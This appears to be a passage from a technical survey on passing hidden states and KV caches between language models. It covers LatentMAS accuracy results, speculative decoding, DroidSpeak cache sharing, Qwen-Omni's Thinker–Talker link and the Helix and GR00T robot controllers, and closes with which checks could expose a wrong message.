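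Training has limits too, since accuracy from the converted cache alone was much lower when the sender was Mistral-7B. The adapter must also be trained for how the system will use its output. Cache-to-Cache trained its adapter to correct the receiver's own cache, and that adapter was useless for replacing the cache.

### Latent steps with the prompts held equal

If the sender and receiver are copies of one model, the receiver can read the sender's cache by construction. But *LatentLens* examined LatentMAS, whose agents take latent steps after reading their prompts, and found that latent messages between copies can lower accuracy.

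The study's main control, Scaffold-Only, keeps the other agents' prompts in the final agent's context but removes the latent steps. Comparing it with the full system isolates what the latent steps add. The next table gives mean accuracy in percent on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science, medicine and programming, with 20 latent steps for each of the three earlier agents.

| Set-up | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
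|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 77.06 | 79.14 | 82.22 |
| Final agent's role prompt only | 76.51 | 79.05 | 81.94 |
| All agents' prompts, no latent steps | 79.16 | 81.64 | 84.35 |
| All agents' prompts and latent steps | 72.92 | 64.20 | 56.92 |
| Agents exchange text | 80.56 | 82.99 | 85.67 |

With only the other agents' prompts added, the models scored about two points higher than a single model, perhaps partly because those prompts repeat the question. Adding the latent steps then lowered the mean score for every model. The losses were statistically significant on four of the seven benchmarks for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and on all seven for Qwen3-14B.

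The two programming benchmarks account for about two thirds of the 4B model's loss and four fifths of the 8B model's. On the other five benchmarks, the 4B model lost an average of 2.9 points and the 8B model 4.5. Most of the extra failures in programming were answers from which the grader couldn't extract valid code. On MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks, such answers rose from 35 to 207 for Qwen3-8B, while programs that ran and failed rose only from 62 to 71. The latent steps seem to have disrupted the final agent's writing more than its knowledge.

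This comparison doesn't test the whole message, because the other agents' prompts are present in both cases. The audit by Cheng and colleagues suggests those prompts matter most, since made-up facts reached the receiver when the cache included the sender's prompt but not when it held only the newest latent steps.

### Tied and untied embeddings

For Qwen3-8B, most of the damage came from the realignment matrix *W*_a. Qwen3-4B has tied embeddings, so one matrix serves as both the embedding table *W*_in and the output matrix *W*_out, and *W*_a is close to the identity. Qwen3-8B has untied embeddings, with two separately learned matrices. Its input and output vectors for the same word are practically unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.004.

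*LatentLens* measured how well *W*_a bridges that gap with the relative error

‖*W*_out *W*_a − *W*_in‖ / ‖*W*_in‖

An error of 0 means a perfect match, and replacing *W*_a with a matrix of zeros would give an error of 1. The error was about 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B and 0.919 for Qwen3-8B. No single linear map would do much better for the 8B model, because *W*_a is almost exactly the least-squares solution. LatentMAS then rescales each vector to the length of an average embedding, so a poor match enters the model at the same length as a good one.

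To see what the model does with these vectors, the researchers replaced them in several ways.

| Input at each latent step | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No latent steps | 79.16 | 81.64 |
| Hidden states, realigned | 72.92 | 64.20 |
| Hidden states, not realigned | 73.69 | 81.47 |
| Zero vectors | 78.93 | 82.59 |
| Random vectors | 43.18 | 81.43 |
| Random vectors, realigned | 42.44 | 76.54 |

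Removing *W*_a restored the 8B model to 81.47 percent, which supports realignment as the cause of the loss. It is weaker evidence that the model can use hidden states without the matrix, because random vectors of the same length gave 81.43 percent. The model may have ignored both.

The zero vectors show that the extra positions do no harm by themselves. They are a less disruptive control than the zeroed caches in Cheng and colleagues' audit. A zeroed cache has zeros in every layer, whereas a zero vector is only an input, and the model still computes ordinary keys and values for that position in the later layers.

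Random vectors had a very different effect on Qwen3-4B, which lost 36 points. A matching embedding table may make a model more sensitive to whatever replaces a word, but the two models also differ in size and other respects, so this comparison can't show that the table caused the difference.

### More steps, less detail

The number of latent steps also affects accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, mean accuracy was 79.45 percent with one step, 74.29 with 10 and 64.29 with 80. Removing *W*_a barely changed this decline, as expected for a tied model. For Qwen3-8B, which is untied, accuracy fell to 65.38 percent within 10 steps and then hardly changed. Without *W*_a, it stayed above 81 percent at every length. The 14B model, also untied, fell from 72.06 percent at 10 steps to 7.22 at 80.

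*LatentLens* also trained linear probes on 191 science questions to predict each question's domain (physics, chemistry or biology) and its subdomain, such as organic chemistry. The scores are macro-F1, which weights rare and common categories equally. Before the first latent step, the hidden states at the end of each agent's prompt predicted the subdomain about as well as those from the text version. The researchers then gave the probe 20 consecutive states together. For the first agent with Qwen3-8B, the subdomain score rose from 43.7 to 62.1 with states from writing text, but fell from 47.1 to 22.6 with latent states.

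Fine detail faded before the broad topic. Averaged over the agents, the score above an uninformed baseline with 20 latent states, as a share of the score with one, was as follows:

| Property | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 83% | 59% |
| Subdomain | 57% | 36% |

The probe scored lower on all 20 states than on the first state alone, even though the 20 include the first and so can't contain less information. The score fell because the probe had to find the same signal among 20 times as many numbers, 51,200 for the 4B model, with fewer than 191 questions to learn from. The drop suggests that the later states add little about the question and make the first state harder to use. Probing each step separately would test this directly.

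*LatentLens* tentatively explains the 4B model's behavior in a similar way. Later vectors contain less and less about the question, but LatentMAS still scales each one to the length of a word embedding, so they increasingly resemble the random vectors that did so much harm. Zero vectors also contain no information, but they don't disturb the model because they have no length.

Training may prevent this decline. *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a related system, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 83.3 percent with no latent steps to 86.8 percent with 80, and stayed there up to 128. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) trains the agents and their cache channel together. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 50.0 percent with no latent steps to 76.7 percent with 10, then varied between 63.3 and 73.3 percent at the other settings. But a text-based team with ordinary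 fine-tuning also reached 76.7 percent, so training on the task may account for much of the improvement.

### Two accounts of LatentMAS

Zou and colleagues, who built LatentMAS, report nearly the opposite of *LatentLens*. In their tests, LatentMAS outperformed both a single model and communication in text, was more accurate with *W*_a than without it, and worked best for Qwen3-14B at 40 to 80 latent steps. *LatentLens* got 7 percent from that model with 80 steps, and the difference is too large to be chance.

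Part of the disagreement is about the single-model baseline. On MedQA, the two papers report almost the same score for LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B, 66.3 and 66.7 percent. For the single model, Zou and colleagues report 47.7 percent and *LatentLens* reports 68.0. *LatentLens* allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, twice the limit that Zou and colleagues set. Their single model probably reached that limit before it finished answering many of the questions. A low limit favours LatentMAS because it writes shorter final answers.

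Looser limits can't explain why *LatentLens* found such low scores in programming. The results for Qwen3-8B suggest a different reason.

| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 75.3 | 74.6 | 80.5 |
| *LatentLens*, with *W*_a | 66.0 | 26.5 | 29.9 |
| *LatentLens*, without *W*_a | 75.3 | 75.1 | 81.7 |

The original scores are close to what *LatentLens* got without the realignment matrix. The two teams may have applied realignment differently, though Zou and colleagues report that it improved accuracy on three tasks. Zou and colleagues also tuned their settings and averaged three runs, whereas *LatentLens* fixed the number of steps in its main comparison and ran each condition once.

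The LatentMAS tests of step depth don't compare runs with equal prompts. According to *LatentLens*, the LatentMAS code discards the earlier agents' caches when the number of steps is zero, so the receiver in a zero-step run lacks their prompts as well as their latent steps. An improvement from zero to 40 steps could therefore come partly from the prompts.

A third study, *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, gives each side some support. It found that latent collaboration outperformed a single agent on programming tests, the area where *LatentLens* found the largest losses. But in the same tests, a random matrix with the same spectrum as *W*_a did better than *W*_a, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that realignment preserves meaning.

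Differences in realignment can't explain the 14-point gap between the two papers' programming scores on Qwen3-4B, because the realignment matrix for that model is nearly the identity. Zou and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to *LatentLens*.

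## Hidden-state handoffs in deployed systems

Engineers already pass hidden states between models to speed up text generation, produce speech and control robots. They mostly report how well the whole system works and rarely test which content the receiver uses. People who rely on these systems also need to know whether errors or omissions in the hidden states would be detected. That depends largely on whether the system compares those states with another source of the same information.

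### Draft models that read the large model's states

A large language model normally needs one full pass for each token it generates. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This saves time because checking five tokens together takes little longer than generating one.

The draft model guesses better if it can read the large model's hidden states. In EAGLE, an earlier system of this kind, it reads the states from the top layer and learns to predict the next ones. *EAGLE-3* (2025) removes the prediction of states, because errors in them accumulated from one guess to the next. The draft model now predicts tokens directly, from a mixture of several layers. *An Empirical Study of Speculative Decoding on Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) gives the computation as

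*a*_{t+1} = Transformer(*e*_t, *g*_t) and *P*_draft(*x*_{t+1}) = softmax(*W* *a*_{t+1})

Here *e*_t is the embedding of the latest token, *W* is an output matrix, and *g*_t combines the large model's states from a low, a middle and a high layer. This fusion step compresses the message.

The large model's states exist only for tokens it has already processed. To guess further ahead, the draft model has to use its own output *a* in place of *g*. EAGLE-3 therefore feeds the draft model its own outputs during training, so it learns to work from either. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) still uses the older objective, training EAGLE-based draft models for four Llama models to match both the hidden states and the logits of the large model.

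In the standard acceptance test, let *q*(*x*) be the draft model's probability for a token and *p*(*x*) the large model's. The system accepts a guess *x* with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*), 0). Adding the two routes to a token gives

min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) + max(*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*), 0) = *p*(*x*)

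so the text has the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the large model gives "left" 60 percent and "right" 40 percent, but a badly informed draft model gives them 90 and 10. The system keeps two thirds of the "left" guesses, which makes 60 percent, and changes the others to "right", which brings "right" to 40.

A bad message therefore costs time but not accuracy. If the draft model makes *k* guesses and the large model accepts each with probability *α*, independently of the others, one pass yields on average

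(1 − *α*^{k+1}) / (1 − *α*)

tokens. With five guesses, that is 3.7 tokens at an acceptance rate of 80 percent and 1.25 at 20 percent. An engineer who monitors the rate would see the message fail, while users would only notice slower replies.

This check is easy to run because the draft model's only task is to predict what the sender would write, and its predictions can be compared directly with the sender's. It doesn't test whether the text is true, since a token passes if both models make the same mistake. A high acceptance rate also doesn't show which content in the hidden states helped. Swapping in states from another text would measure a pairing effect here too, using the acceptance rate instead of accuracy.

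### Caches shared between fine-tuned models

Companies often run several fine-tuned versions of one base model, and these may all need to read the same text. Normally each version computes its own KV cache. With *DroidSpeak* (2024), the receiver reuses the sender's keys and values for some layers and recomputes the others. The receiver has no special training for this, so the method relies on the two models having similar weights.

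In one of the paper's examples, the receiving model reuses the keys and values for layers 1 to 3 and recomputes layers 4 to 10. To start at layer 4, it needs the hidden states that enter that layer, which the paper calls the E cache. The system sends the E cache first, so the receiver can start on layer 4 while the keys and values for layers 1 to 3 are still arriving.

DroidSpeak chooses which layers to recompute by measuring how much benchmark accuracy falls when the receiver reuses the cache in one layer and recomputes all the others. It then recomputes the layers that caused the largest drops. *LRAgent* (2026), which uses DroidSpeak as a baseline, reports that the recommended setting is to recompute about a third of the layers. *LRAgent* repeated the procedure on HotpotQA and selected 11 of 32 layers for Llama-3.1-8B and 12 of 36 for Ministral-8B.

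The method reduces computation more than message size. If the 11 Llama layers formed one block, each position would still need keys and values for the other 21 layers, plus one hidden state. That comes to 47,104 numbers, or 72 percent of a full cache. LRAgent points out that in many recent models a hidden state is about twice the size of one layer's keys and values.

The layer-by-layer ablation measures where a foreign cache hurts performance, but not which content the receiver uses. The losses measured one layer at a time may not add up to the loss from reusing twenty layers together. Recomputing can't undo every difference, because it starts from the sender's hidden states. If Deng and colleagues are right that errors in hidden states do less harm than errors in keys, starting from hidden states is at least safer than starting from keys.

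### From text to speech in Qwen's Omni models

Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models read text, sound, images and video, and most versions can reply in speech. One part, the Thinker, writes the reply as text, and a smaller part, the Talker, generates the speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Thinker passes the Talker each token it writes along with that token's hidden state, as *SHANKS* (2025) describes.

In the next version, Qwen3-Omni, the Talker no longer receives the Thinker's hidden representations of text. It receives the text itself, the conversation so far, and the Thinker's vectors for sound and images. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) argues that tokens and embeddings contain effectively the same information about a text, but that the Talker needs the sound vectors to preserve what words leave out, such as a speaker's tone of voice in a translation.

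The argument is right for embeddings, but the hidden states in Qwen2.5-Omni also reflected the context, which may have made them easier to use than the words alone. For example, the Thinker has already determined whether "lead" in its reply is a metal or a verb. Without those states, the Talker has to determine this again to pronounce the word. The Talker has about 3 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the Thinker.

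Qwen3-Omni also introduced a new audio encoder, a new way of coding speech and new architectures for both parts, so comparing its speech with Qwen2.5-Omni's can't isolate the effect of removing the hidden states.

The team also gives a practical reason. With text as the link, a safety filter or search tool can change the reply before the Talker reads it. If a filter had replaced a word in Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker would still have received the hidden state computed for the original word. SHANKS has a similar problem. It trains Qwen2.5-Omni to reason silently while the user is still talking and withholds that reasoning from the Talker, but it still passes on the hidden states of the reply, which can attend to the reasoning and may contain traces of it.

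The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the same division, with words passed as text and other inputs as vectors. Sound is compressed further, from 12.5 vectors per second to 6.25, so a minute of speech takes 375 positions instead of 750. In Qwen3-Omni, text and speech tokens ran on parallel tracks, and because the two advance at different rates, the Talker could skip words, mispronounce them or read numbers ambiguously. The main change to the link is that Qwen3.5-Omni puts both in one sequence and limits the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens. If a reply has 10 text tokens and 50 speech tokens, the Talker may produce at most 20 speech tokens by the time it has read four text tokens.

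A newer model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, outputs only text, and Alibaba's documentation refers developers who need speech to Qwen3.5-Omni, according to *Alibaba lance Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, un modèle d'IA omnimodal capable de produire des vidéos*. DoNews' *阿里千问发布全模态大模型Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026) mentions a real-time version released alongside it but doesn't explain how that version would produce speech.

Other developers have since added a hidden-state link after the Talker. *XBot-Omni* (2026), a robot model whose Talker is modelled on Qwen3.5-Omni's, passes the Talker's hidden states to an Actor, which generates the robot's actions. The Actor can therefore start before the system has synthesised any sound.

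### Slow planners and fast controllers in robots

Figure's *Helix* controls the upper body of a humanoid robot with two models. The slow one, S2, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It condenses a camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and a command in ordinary language into a single vector, which it updates 7 to 9 times a second. The fast one, S1, has 80 million parameters and sends movement commands 200 times a second. It reads the latest vector alongside features it computes from the camera images itself. S1 therefore uses each vector for 22 to 29 control steps.

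Figure trained the two models together on about 500 hours of demonstrations, using the error in the predicted actions as the loss. The error signal passes back through the vector to S2, so S2 learns to include whatever improves S1's movements, and the loss doesn't reward preserving anything else. Figure also offset the two models' inputs during training to match the delay between them on the robot, so S1 learned to act on a slightly outdated vector.

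The design provides some evidence of what S1 uses, because only S2 reads the command. When Figure told a robot to "Pick up the desert item", the robot chose a toy cactus. If S1 reliably picks different objects from the same scene under different commands, the choice must come from the vector. The vector needs to carry very little information for this, since identifying one object out of 16 takes 4 bits and S1 can get the object's location from its own camera images. Figure reports success with thousands of unfamiliar objects but gives no failure rate.

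In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, S1 controls the robot's whole body and also reads palm cameras and touch sensors, but it still depends on latent vectors from S2. A third network, S0, with 10 million parameters, turns S1's target joint positions into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. Figure doesn't give the size of the latent vector in either announcement, or report a test that removes it or swaps it for another. Li and Shi at least replaced the message with zeros and noise in their pair of game-playing models.

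Figure announced Helix 2.5 on September 17, 2026. Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model, but Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random weights on its own recordings of human behaviour, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026). What Figure published about the sender in Helix 02 may therefore not apply to Helix 2.5. In 30 homes where Figure had collected no data, the robots completed 237 of 420 household tasks, against 35 of 420 for the same architecture without the pretraining. This comparison isolates the effect of the pretraining and does not test the effect of a message between models.

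NVIDIA's robot model *GR00T N1* (2025) passes the outputs of a vision-language model with 1.34 billion parameters to a diffusion transformer, which refines random numbers into motor commands. The released version has 2.2 billion parameters in total, so about 0.86 billion are outside the vision-language model, more than ten times as many as in Helix's S1.

The two controllers depend on their messages to different degrees. In NVIDIA's overview, GR00T N1's controller receives the vision-language model's outputs, the robot's state and encoded actions, but no separate camera input. It can therefore get an object's position only from the message. If the robot reliably grasps objects in new places, the message must have carried usable information about where they were. The same success with Helix would be weaker evidence, because its controller, S1, also receives camera images directly.

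### What would expose a wrong message

| System | What the receiver has besides the message | What could expose an error |
|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-3 | The tokens so far | The large model's check of every token |
| DroidSpeak | The layers it recomputes | Comparison with a fully recomputed cache |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | The reply as text | Comparison of the speech with the text |
| Helix | Camera images, wrist and finger positions | The robot's visible behaviour |
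| GR00T N1 | The state of the robot | The robot's visible behaviour |

Only speculative decoding makes the comparison as part of producing its output. DroidSpeak checks accuracy before deployment, as an average over a benchmark. If reusing a cache makes one receiver misread the side door's code, the average won't reveal it. The receiver can compute the whole cache itself to provide an exact reference. Doing that for every request would cancel the savings, but an operator could do it for a small sample and compare the answers.

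In the newer Qwen models, a developer can transcribe the speech and compare it with the Thinker's text, which would catch a skipped word or a misread number. No similar check exists for the information still passed as vectors. If the Talker misclassifies a worried caller as cheerful and speaks in the wrong tone, a listener might notice, but the transcript would still match the Thinker's text.

Helix has some protection against brief errors, because S2 processes the scene again and replaces the vector within about a seventh of a second. This doesn't help if S2 misinterprets the command the same way each time, or if it stalls and S1 keeps using the last vector. Figure describes no check on the vector's age or content. S1 does estimate what percentage of the task is complete, so that the robot can stop when it finishes. But the estimate uses the same vector, so S1 could well report that the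 task is complete after the robot picks up the wrong object.

People checked the outcome of each run in the Helix 2.5 trials. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task without a safety intervention. This scoring doesn't show why a run failed, so the 183 failures could have come from poor vision, a misunderstood goal or a clumsy grip.

Omissions are harder to notice than garbled messages because the receiver usually still produces something sensible. When Tirmazi and colleagues tested the compaction endpoint, only a comparison with the original list showed that the answers were no better than guesses. Similarly, a robot told to put a cup on the second shelf might receive a vector that encodes the cup and the shelves but not which shelf to use. It would then put the cup on one of them, and only someone who remembered the command could tell whether it was the right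 one.
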